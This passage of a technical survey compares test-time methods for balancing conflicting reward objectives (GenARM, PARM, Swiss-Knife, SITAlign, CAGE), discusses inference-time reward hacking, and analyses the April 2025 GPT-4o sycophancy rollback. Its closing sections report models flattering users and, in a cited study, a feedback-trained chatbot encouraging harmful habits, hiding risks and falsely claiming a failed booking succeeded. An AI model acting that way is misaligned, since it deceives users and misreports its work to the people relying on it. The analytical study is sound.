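π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_frozen(y_t | x, y_<t) × π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)^(1/β).

Suppose the frozen model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With β = 1, the products are 0.06, 0.18 and 0.03, so the second token's probability rises from 30% to 67%. With β = 2 it rises only to 49%.

The proof covers whole responses, but GenARM applies the rule token by token. A token's probability under π_r reflects the rewards of all the responses it could lead to, weighted equally, while the exact solution weights them by how likely the frozen model is to write them. GenARM can therefore favour an opening whose good endings the frozen model would rarely produce. MOD has a similar problem.

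GenARM worked much better than the earlier methods ARGS and Transfer-Q. When GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, GenARM beat ARGS in 65% of comparisons and lost in 26%, with similar results against Transfer-Q. Against a model tuned with DPO, it won 48% and lost 45%. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens.

### Several objectives

With several objectives, GenARM uses one reward model for each and multiplies them together:

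π(y_t | x, y_<t) ∝ π_frozen(y_t | x, y_<t) × Π_i π_i(y_t | x, y_<t)^(α_i/β),

where π_i is the reward model for objective i and α_i is its trade-off weight. MOD's variant for large models has almost the same formula, but divides by the untuned small model's prediction. GenARM has nothing to divide by, since its training loss leaves out the reference model.

Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on helpfulness and harmlessness with Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model. GPT-4 judged the answers. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two objectives than rewarded soups, and its results were about as good as those from retraining with reinforcement learning for each set of weights.

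In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out two weaknesses of GenARM. Like MOD, it has to run an extra model for every added objective. Its reward models are also trained separately, so their rewards may conflict when combined and pull the answer away from the requested balance.

### One reward model for every trade-off

PARM replaces these models with a single reward model whose parameters depend on the trade-off weights. An ordinary LoRA adapter adds the product B·A to a parameter matrix, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

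θ(α) = θ₀ + s × B·W(α)·A.

Here θ₀ is the original matrix, s is a fixed scale and α is the list of trade-off weights. In the experiments, W was 8 by 8 and had two 4-by-4 blocks, with zeros elsewhere. The first block, W₁, is the same for every α, so it can represent what the objectives have in common. A linear layer computes the second block, W₂, from α. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and two objectives, an ordinary adapter has 65,536 trainable parameters, and this one has 48 more.

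Lin and colleagues prove that B·W·A can combine the columns of B and the rows of A in more ways than B·A can. For any one α, though, B·W is a matrix of the same shape as B, so an ordinary adapter of the same size could make the same change. The advantage is that the same B and A work for every α.

A training step begins by drawing trade-off weights at random, say 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. The linear layer turns these into W₂, which fixes the reward model's parameters for this step. The reward model then processes one batch of pairs labelled for helpfulness and another labelled for harmlessness, using GenARM's loss on both. If a chosen response has a log-probability of −80 and the rejected one −100, then with β_r = 0.01 the loss for that pair is −log σ(0.2), or 0.60. If the average losses on the two batches are 0.60 and 0.70, the total loss is

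0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63.

Gradient descent adjusts B, A, W₁ and the linear layer to reduce this total, and the next step draws new trade-off weights.

Adding losses in this way differs from adding rewards. The safety dataset labels each pair for both objectives, and the two labels can disagree. If response 1 is more helpful, response 2 is more harmless, and helpfulness has 70% of the weight, the weighted loss is lowest when the reward model gives response 1 a 70% chance of being preferred. PARM therefore weights the two sets of labels in the requested proportions, and a label counts the same whether one response is slightly or much better than the other.

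PARM also draws its trade-off weights at random from a fixed distribution, a practice Lee, Cho and Park warn against, so the hardest trade-offs may be under-trained.

### The four-method comparison on Alpaca

Lin and colleagues compared PARM with rewarded soups, MOD and GenARM on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. All four methods started from Alpaca-7B and used 8,000 training examples. Rewarded soups and MOD each used two models tuned with DPO, while GenARM and PARM kept Alpaca frozen. Two public reward models scored the answers to 1,500 test questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. The trade-off weights varied in steps of 0.1.

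*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) and *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test. In the table, HV is hypervolume and MIP is mean inner product, which measures agreement with the requested trade-off. Higher is better for both, but the figures are comparable only within the same study.

| Method | HV, Lin | MIP, Lin | HV, Xie | MIP, Xie | HV, Chen | MIP, Chen |
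|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 | 68.54 | 1.61 | – | – |
| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 | 88.73 | 2.36 | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 | 97.68 | 1.78 | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 | 108.95 | 2.75 | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.16 | 3.58 | – | – |

In Lin and colleagues' own test, PARM's hypervolume is 14% higher than GenARM's. Most of that gain seems to come from the adapter's design. A single reward model with a simpler adapter, in which the trade-off weights only rescale fixed directions, reached a hypervolume of 101.81, barely more than GenARM's. PARM was also trained for two passes over the data, while GenARM's reward models were trained for one, which may have helped PARM.

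The second metric is the average, over all requests, of the weighted sum of the rewards under the requested trade-off weights. It mixes control with overall quality. For example, a model that always scores 5 on both objectives gets 5, even if the requested weights don't affect its responses, while a model that moves in equal steps from scores of 0 and 6 to 6 and 0, exactly as requested, gets 4.2.

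GenARM's low score of 0.80 may be partly due to the settings. Xu and colleagues had used coefficients of up to 5 for harmlessness and up to 1 for helpfulness. Lin and colleagues kept both between 0 and 1, which could leave the harmlessness reward too weak. In Xie, Ban and colleagues' rerun, GenARM's hypervolume hardly changed, but its agreement score more than doubled.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues reran the comparison and got the reverse order, with MOD first and PARM last. They used 1,000 test questions and shorter answers, and always picked the most likely token. They also describe MOD as combining the models' parameters, which is what soups do, so it isn't clear which method they ran. But GenARM also beat PARM in their rerun, so PARM's lead depends on details of the setup that have little to do with its design.

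UniARM is PARM's direct successor. Its adapter computes features that are the same for every user, then scales and shifts them according to the trade-off weights. UniARM also adds a second loss, which labels each pair using the weighted sum of the two responses' scores, so the size of a score difference now matters. Without this loss, the hypervolume was 123.53. But the scores behind these labels appear to come from the same reward models used for evaluation, so part of the gain may be over-optimisation.

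### Small models guiding larger ones

In the main Alpaca test, the reward model is as large as the model it guides. The method saves more training compute when the reward model is much smaller than the model it guides. Xu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model and used it to guide Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Guiding the 70-billion-parameter model achieved more than 70% of the improvement that came from tuning it with DPO. At every size, guidance also beat generating 16 answers and picking the one that an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model scored highest.

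Lin and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter reward models to guide Alpaca-65B. PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.73, GenARM 114.76 and MOD's variant for large models 96.57. Their agreement scores were 3.46, 1.81 and 2.94 respectively. In Chen, Zhu and colleagues' version, GenARM again scored higher than PARM, by 262 to 222.

PARM's speed advantage depends on how large the reward models are. Lin and colleagues also guided Llama 2 7B Chat with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Generating 512 tokens took 39.0 seconds with PARM and 48.4 with GenARM. Using one reward model instead of three saved only a fifth of the time, because the frozen model accounts for most of the computation. When Xie, Ban and colleagues guided a 13-billion-parameter model with 7-billion-parameter reward models, generating 128 tokens took 8.7 seconds with PARM and 18.6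 with GenARM.

### Guidance for personal preferences

GenARM and PARM need a reward model trained on every objective a user might choose. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use token-level rewards for preferences described in words, such as a wish for expert or creative answers. The reward for a token is

w_p · φ(token),

where φ is a list of features of the token in its context and w_p is a list of numbers computed from the description p. This is the weighted sum of shared functions that PAL and LoRe use, applied to single tokens. The features come from comparing a reward model's predictions before and after tuning. Training first learns the features with w_p held constant, then freezes them and learns to compute w_p from descriptions. At test time, PAD adds the reward to the frozen model's log-probability for each of its ten most likely tokens and picks the highest total.

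The table gives percentage win rates against the unguided Llama 3 8B model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each rate is an average across helpfulness, harmlessness and humour on the Personalized Soups prompts.

| Method | One preference at a time | All three at once |
|---|---|---|
| PAD | 84 | 78 |
| Stating the preference in the prompt | 78 | 76 |
| Personalized Soups | – | 81 |
| MOD | – | 74 |

PAD's lead over stating the preference in the prompt is small, and almost disappears when PAD has to serve all three preferences at once. Its advantage is clearer with preferences absent from training, where it beat prompting on all eight combinations of expert or elementary, informative or concise, and creative or factual. The same reward model also improved four other base models without retraining. Generation took two to three times as long and needed about 17 gigabytes of extra memory. The users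 were simulated and stated their preferences outright, so the results don't show whether PAD could serve someone whose tastes must be inferred from a few choices.

Some newer work does without a large reward model. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) gets the reward from the language model itself, by comparing its predictions with and without each trait of a persona. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, use a network of 1 to 30 million parameters that takes the generating model's internal state as input. They trained it to predict how closely an answer's wording would match what the user had written. When used to choose among finished answers, it beat four general reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on all nine datasets. Using it to guide individual tokens achieved only part of that gain. GenARM, by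 contrast, did better than choosing from 16 answers, although Ma, Zhang and Zhao's network, like ARGS's reward model, had been trained to score finished answers.

### Untested on current models

The main tests of GenARM and PARM use Alpaca, Llama 2 and Tulu 2, all from 2023, and at most three objectives. The judges are reward models or GPT-4, with no human ratings to check the comparisons, so the gains could include some over-optimisation. Newer models may also have less room for improvement, since they already balance helpfulness and harmlessness much better than Alpaca does.

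The most recent work on current models tunes the model itself. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, train one adapter per objective with reinforcement learning and mix the adapters according to the user's trade-off weights, both in training and at test time. No reward model runs during generation. With Qwen3.5 9B, their method reached a hypervolume of 0.87, compared with 0.78 for the best of the other methods they tested, which did not include GenARM or PARM. They also counted how often raising an objective's weight lowered its score, which tests control more directly than the mean inner product does. This happened once for helpfulness and never for harmlessness.

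Guiding a frozen model is useful when tuning it is too expensive, but it requires access to the model's next-token probabilities and, like MOD, a shared tokenizer. A customer who receives only finished text from a commercial model can't use GenARM or PARM, though the company that runs the model can.

A trade-off weight is also a poor guide to how safe an answer will be. In one of Lin and colleagues' sample conversations, the guided model still gave harmful advice when harmlessness had a weight of 0.4. At 0.7, it advised against the idea but still listed some ways of doing it.

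## Swiss-Knife, CAGE and thresholds: rules for combining rewards that conflict

Trade-off weights can mislead because reward models use different scales. Suppose that across possible responses to a prompt, helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 5 and harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 1. A user gives helpfulness a trade-off weight of 0.2 and harmlessness 0.8. Raising helpfulness by one standard deviation adds 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 to the weighted sum, while raising harmlessness by one standard deviation adds only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Helpfulness therefore has more influence, although the user gave it a quarter as much weight. To get the intended balance, the user would have to enter weights of about 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.95 for harmlessness.

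Training on comparisons doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the scale of each reward poorly determined, as it did for VPL's users.

### Standardised scores and pairwise comparisons

Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues designed *Swiss-Knife*, published in September 2026, to correct the mismatch during generation. At each step, a small language model proposes seven continuations. Three adapters, tuned with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score each continuation by how much more likely it is under the tuned model than under the untuned one. For each objective, Swiss-Knife subtracts the average of the seven scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. It then applies the trade-off weights and adds the weighted scores. In the example above, the more helpful response now gains 0.2 and the more harmless one 0.8, as the user intended.

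Swiss-Knife then compares the continuations in pairs. Leaving aside a term for fluency, the probability that continuation i beats continuation j is

Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/√(σ_i² + σ_j²)),

where μ is a continuation's weighted total, σ is an estimate of how uncertain that total is, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two totals differ by 1 and both uncertainties are 0.5, the better continuation wins with probability 92%. If both uncertainties are 2, it wins with probability 64%, so doubtful scores count for less. Five rounds of comparisons update a rating for each continuation, using the Elo rule from chess. Finally, Swiss-Knife draws one continuation at random, with higher chances for those that have better ratings and totals.

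When the rewards are standardised, multiplying any of them by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the ranking of the continuations (the invariance theorem). Each reward's influence then equals its trade-off weight. Without standardisation, its influence is that weight times the standard deviation of its scores.

The stability theorem concerns errors in the scores. If a method always picks the continuation with the highest total, an error only slightly larger than half the gap between the top two can switch the choice completely. With pairwise comparisons and a random draw, the choice probabilities change at most in proportion to the error. Much of this protection comes from the random draw, because an intermediate step in the proof shows that drawing with softmax probabilities gives a similar guarantee even without pairwise comparisons.

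### What standardisation achieved

Karmakar and colleagues tested seven sets of trade-off weights on 120 prompts each. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated quality, safety and honesty from 0 to 1. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Combined | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 | 2.1 |
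| Unguided model | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 24.5 |
| Best of 7 answers | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 | – |
| Rewarded soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 | – |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 | 8.1 |

The best baseline was the model with no guidance. MOD was the safest because it refused two thirds of the prompts. Swiss-Knife's lead may partly come from the model that generates its continuations, which has 3 billion parameters and was already tuned to follow instructions. The unguided baseline is a different model with 7 billion parameters, and the comparison doesn't include the smaller model on its own.

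The rewards did differ in scale, with a typical standard deviation within a batch of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal trade-off weights and no standardisation, honesty has only 9% of the influence under the theorem. When Karmakar and colleagues removed standardisation, the combined score on half of the prompts fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty dropped most and safety hardly changed, as the theorem predicts. But they removed standardisation everywhere, including from the final draw, where the tournament ratings then outweighed the rewards by about 500 to 1, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the mismatch between objectives.

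The trade-off weights influenced the ranking correctly but did not give users much control over the answers. The correlation between the weight requested for an objective and the score on that objective was 0.21, which was not statistically significant. Putting all the weight on honesty gave an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings. The random draw of continuations may be one reason. With the settings used, a continuation one standard deviation above average in both rating and total reward was only about 1.4 times as likely to be chosen as an average one.

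The uncertainty estimates also added little information. Randomly shuffling them among the continuations worked about as well as leaving them in place, although setting them all to zero was slightly worse. They measure an adapter's uncertainty about the next word, which is weak evidence of whether its reward is right.

Standardising within a batch keeps only relative scores. It therefore magnifies trivial differences when all seven continuations are harmless, and it gives the least dangerous one a good harmlessness score even when all seven are dangerous.

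### Compromises that no weighted sum picks

Rescaling does not remove another limit of weighted sums. Suppose that three responses have these scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Nothing beats C on both objectives, so it is on the Pareto front. But if helpfulness has weight w, the weighted sums are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.4 for C. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so C never has the highest sum. Standardising the scores only shifts and stretches the two axes, so C stays below the straight line between A and B. Karmakar and colleagues state in their theorem that standardisation doesn't change which trade-offs are reachable, only which weights reach them.

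A rule that requires at least 0.3 on each objective picks C, because A and B both fail it. Tchebycheff scalarisation also picks C, because it chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score is smallest. With equal trade-off weights and an ideal of 1 on both objectives, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for A and B and 0.3 for C. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that this rule can reach the whole front but is harder to train with, because taking a maximum makes the objective non-smooth. In a small simulated environment, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that the rule reached several solutions that weighted sums missed, but not the whole front.

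Judged by average scores, the weighted sum loses nothing by missing the compromise C, because a policy that answers with A half the time and B the other half averages 0.5 on both objectives, which is better than C. But each user who asks once gets either a harmful answer or a useless one, so someone who wants a tolerable answer every time should prefer C. The problem also disappears if the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which applies Tchebycheff scalarisation to the software around AI agents, reports that its fronts were narrow and that on one benchmark a single candidate eventually did best on both objectives.

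### Setting a floor: SITAlign

Threshold methods let a developer set a minimum for some objectives and maximise another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduced one called SITAlign. It is based on Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, in which people often pursue one main goal and accept anything good enough on the others.

At each token, SITAlign looks for the distribution that maximises

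average of Q₁ − β × KL,

subject to the average of Q_i being at least b_i for every other objective i. Here Q_i is the expected final reward on objective i if the answer continues with a given token, b_i is the floor, and the KL divergence is measured from the reference model. The solution is

π(token) ∝ π_ref(token) × exp((Q₁ + Σ_i λ_i Q_i)/β),

with a multiplier λ_i that is never negative. This is again a weighted sum, but the situation sets the trade-off weights. If an objective already meets its floor, its multiplier is zero and it has no effect. If it falls short, the multiplier rises until the floor holds.

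For example, suppose the reference model gives two tokens equal probability and β is 1. Token S has an expected helpfulness of 2 and harmlessness of −16, and token T has 1 and −8. Helpfulness alone would give S a probability of 73%, for an average harmlessness of −13.8. With a floor of −12, the multiplier becomes 0.125, the two tokens become equally likely, and average harmlessness is exactly −12.

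Half of the continuations still start with S and are expected to score −16. The floor applies to an average over possible next tokens, so individual answers can still fall below it. In the example with A, B and C, maximising helpfulness with an average harmlessness of at least 0.3, and no KL penalty, gives A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time, and never C. To guarantee C, the rule has to reject individual responses below the floor.

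The study chose its harmlessness floor by scoring responses from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and asking GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless, so even a response that meets the floor may be harmful. SITAlign also has to approximate both the multipliers and the expected rewards. It estimates the rewards with Transfer-Q, the slow method that finishes the answer for each candidate token.

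In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. The study set the floor so that SITAlign won or tied on harmlessness half the time. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was then 22.3% higher than MOD's, while MOD did better on harmlessness. This shows that SITAlign gave up harmlessness beyond what the floor required in exchange for helpfulness. MOD might have reached the same balance with less weight on harmlessness, so the result doesn't show that a floor achieves a better trade-off. Raising the floor made answers more harmless and less helpful, but harmlessness levelled off past a certain point.

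### When a floor suits better than a weight

With a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for any amount of harm. This kind of trade-off works for qualities such as friendliness and brevity, where users will accept a little less of one for more of the other. It works badly for instructions on making a weapon, because a clearer explanation doesn't compensate for the danger. A floor on a reward is better when falling below it is unacceptable and rising further above it adds little.

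A floor, however, requires a score that means the same thing for every prompt. Bradley-Terry training uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so a score of −12 may mean something different for a question about cooking than for one about chemicals. The standardised scores in Swiss-Knife don't meet this requirement either, because they are relative to the batch. One option is the probability that a person would judge the response harmful, which the developer would have to check on different kinds of prompt.

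If no response meets the floor, a rule that applies to individual responses needs a fallback, such as refusing. Karmakar and colleagues suggest adding a harmfulness threshold to Swiss-Knife before the final draw, because their random selection sometimes picked mildly harmful text when a refusal would have been right.

Other work varies what the floor covers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) fits a single multiplier on a small set of calibration prompts and uses it everywhere. This takes far less computation than finding new multipliers for every token, but it weighs reward against safety cost the same way for every prompt, so risky prompts get no extra caution. The method worked best with best-of-N sampling, which generates N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For token-by-token guidance, it is only a heuristic. *On Almost Surely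 Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) starts from a budget for an answer's expected safety cost, but aims to keep the cost within budget with probability one, a stronger condition that is closer to what people usually mean by a safety limit.

### CAGE: influence as the outcome of a game

CAGE, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced in May 2026, combines objectives through a common-agency game instead of fixing each objective's influence in advance or setting a floor. In this kind of game, an idea from economics, several parties offer payments to one agent whose decision affects them all. Here the parties are the objectives, and the agent is a frozen language model choosing its next token. The rewards come from token-level reward models trained as in GenARM.

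For every candidate token, objective j sets an incentive y_j. This is its actual influence on the model, and it must satisfy

0 ≤ y_j ≤ w_j × q_j,

where q_j is the token's reward on that objective and w_j is the user's trade-off weight. The model then chooses each token with probability proportional to

π_ref(token) × exp(Σ_j y_j/τ),

where a small τ makes the incentives count for more. Objective j's payoff is the average of w_j q_j − y_j over the model's choices. A larger incentive makes a favoured token more likely but costs more each time the model picks it. In equilibrium, no objective could improve its payoff by changing its own incentives.

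Suppose that the reference model gives tokens A and B equal probability and τ is 0.1. One objective's reward, multiplied by its trade-off weight, is 0.6 for A and 0 for B, and the other's is 0 for A and 0.4 for B. Applying both rewards in full, as a weighted sum does, gives A a probability of 88%. In the game, the equilibrium incentives are about 0.31 for A and 0.25 for B, which gives A a probability of 65%, so the stronger objective has a smaller advantage in this case.

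Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium policy exists, so the result does not depend on which equilibrium an algorithm finds. Their algorithm repeatedly computes each objective's best incentives while holding the others fixed, and it is not guaranteed to converge. They also state that the equilibrium maximises the weighted reward minus a KL penalty and a further penalty for making any token much rarer than in the reference model. This formula does not fit the example above, where the formula's maximum is at 50%. The proof treats one term as constant although it changes with the policy.

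Even with the bound on influence, rewards need a common scale for the trade-off weights to have the effect the user expects. If the first objective's reward model used numbers five times as large, its limit would also be five times as high, and A's probability would rise from 65% to 96%.

The table gives hypervolumes from CAGE's tests. Within each row, higher values are better. The Alpaca tests used helpfulness and harmlessness, and the Llama test added humour.

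| Frozen model | MOD | GenARM | PARM | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 114 | 111 | 103 | 261 |
| Alpaca-65B | – | 262 | 222 | 356 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | – | 7.17 | – | 7.26 |

The Alpaca-7B result is striking, but the increase from 114 to 261 is 129%, not more than 200% as the paper claims. With three objectives, the gain almost vanishes. CAGE was much better at trading helpfulness against humour, but worse than GenARM at trading harmlessness against humour. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Llama model may already be so harmless that the game can do little to improve its harmlessness.

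It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the game. CAGE considers only the 50 most likely tokens, divides the reward model's probabilities by the frozen model's, and multiplies the resulting incentives by ten because τ is 0.1. GenARM did none of this in the comparison. Comparing CAGE with a plain weighted sum that uses the same rewards, 50 tokens and τ would isolate the effect of the game. PARM's hypervolume also rose, from 103 to 177, when the game replaced its usual way of combining rewards, but that comparison has the same weakness.

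CAGE needs no training apart from the reward models, but it solves the game again for every token. It took 67.0 seconds per prompt, compared with 22.3 for GenARM and 14.3 for PARM. Answering 1,000 prompts with one set of trade-off weights took almost 19 hours on a single GPU. Chen, Zhu and colleagues expect that starting each calculation from the previous token's solution could reduce the time.

### Over-optimisation at test time

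All these rules can over-optimise a flawed reward, even though no model's parameters change at test time. This is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling.

Suppose a reward model judges most responses well but gives its highest scores to a faulty kind that makes up 1% of what the language model writes. If we choose the highest-scoring sample, the chance of choosing a faulty one is 10% with ten samples, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 512. Drawing more samples at first provides better ordinary answers, but later it mostly makes a faulty response more likely to be chosen.

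*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. If true quality first rises with the reward model's score and then falls, it has at most one peak as the number of samples grows. A developer can then look for that peak and stop there, although a more irregular pattern of errors could produce several peaks.

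*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the effect on problems with known answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a small reward model called OASST chose one. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains a mixture of reasoning tasks.

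| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with caution, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On BigBench-Hard, picking the answer with the highest reward out of 512 almost never gave a correct one. Yu, Wu and Block propose a remedy they call caution, which lowers the score of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, but it also helped on the other tests.

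On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, however, caution worked better without the reward model, because an answer's typicality was a better guide to correctness than OASST's score. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the damage a weak reward model can do than of how caution would perform with a good one.

A stronger reward model reduces the problem. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had Phi-3-Mini answer GSM8K problems and used several reward models to choose from 8,192 answers. Compared with the model's ordinary accuracy, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% with OASST and raised it by 13.1% with ArmoRM, a larger reward model. The team's own remedy raised accuracy by 0.9% with OASST and by 12.4% with ArmoRM, so with ArmoRM it did about as well as best-of-N.

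That remedy replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence. The KL-based solution multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by exp(r/β), so an overrated response can become far more likely. The new penalty changes the multiplier to (r − c)/β, or zero if r is below c, where c is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.4, the multiplier for a reward of 1.0 is six times the multiplier for a reward of 0.5, compared with 148 times under the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues proved that their method guarantees a level of quality however many samples it draws, whereas best-of-N has no such guarantee and can get worse with more samples. They also point out that the KL-based solution can fall short of this guarantee whatever the value of β. MOD, GenARM and PARM all build on that solution.

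Khalaf and colleagues keep the exponential form but tune its strength. Soft best-of-N draws an answer at random, favouring those with high scores, instead of always taking the top one. Best-of-Poisson draws the number of samples at random, which closely approximates the KL-based solution with only one setting to tune. Their algorithm HedgeTune finds the setting at which true quality peaks. In a simulation where the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, a tuned soft best-of-N achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 samples. HedgeTune first needs some true scores, either from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer.

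These experiments used one reward at a time. With several rewards, each set of weights creates a different combined reward with different errors, so an amount of search that suits equal weights may be too much for a user who gives humour a weight of 0.9. The SITAlign study doesn't establish whether floors reduce over-optimisation. Once harmlessness meets its floor, there is no further pressure to exploit errors in the harmlessness reward, but the search for helpfulness continues and may favour harmful answers that the harmlessness model wrongly scores above the floor.

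## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user approval against other reward signals

The conflicts between rewards described so far arose in experiments, but in April 2025 one affected ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more detailed and appeared on 2 May.

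According to the second account, OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals at once, based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model, much as trade-off weights do in a weighted sum of objectives.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured, how it weighted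 the signals or how the model behaved without the new reward, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

Changes that are harmless alone could be harmful in combination. Suppose the combined reward for a candid answer is 0.12 higher than for a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces this gap by 0.08. Either change alone leaves the candid answer's reward 0.04 higher, but both make the flattering answer's reward 0.04 higher. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the tuned model gives the candid answer 77% of the time before the changes, 60% after one of them and 40% after both.

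### Why the tests did not stop the launch

OpenAI ran automated tests of the update's maths, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety tests focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked with the model to assess its behaviour. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

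The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked it. The company launched the model despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call.

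The update looks like a case of over-optimisation, and the user trial was a poor check on it. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also trained the model to earn, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was only a stopgap, because OpenAI had to restore the earlier parameters to undo what the model had learned from the rewards.

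OpenAI then changed its procedures, committing to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

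### What user ratings can teach a model

A thumbs-up records what a user thinks of an answer at that moment. Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, listed reasons why a user's approval can differ from the user's interest. People may like answers that confirm their views, and the harm from bad advice may appear only later. Users often can't see what a chatbot has done. A few users may reward harmful answers on purpose.

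Williams and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an already safety-trained model, on simulated ratings. In each round, a language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method related to DPO that needs only individually labelled answers instead of pairs.

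The experiments used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted support for habits such as gambling or drug use. The chatbot claimed a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

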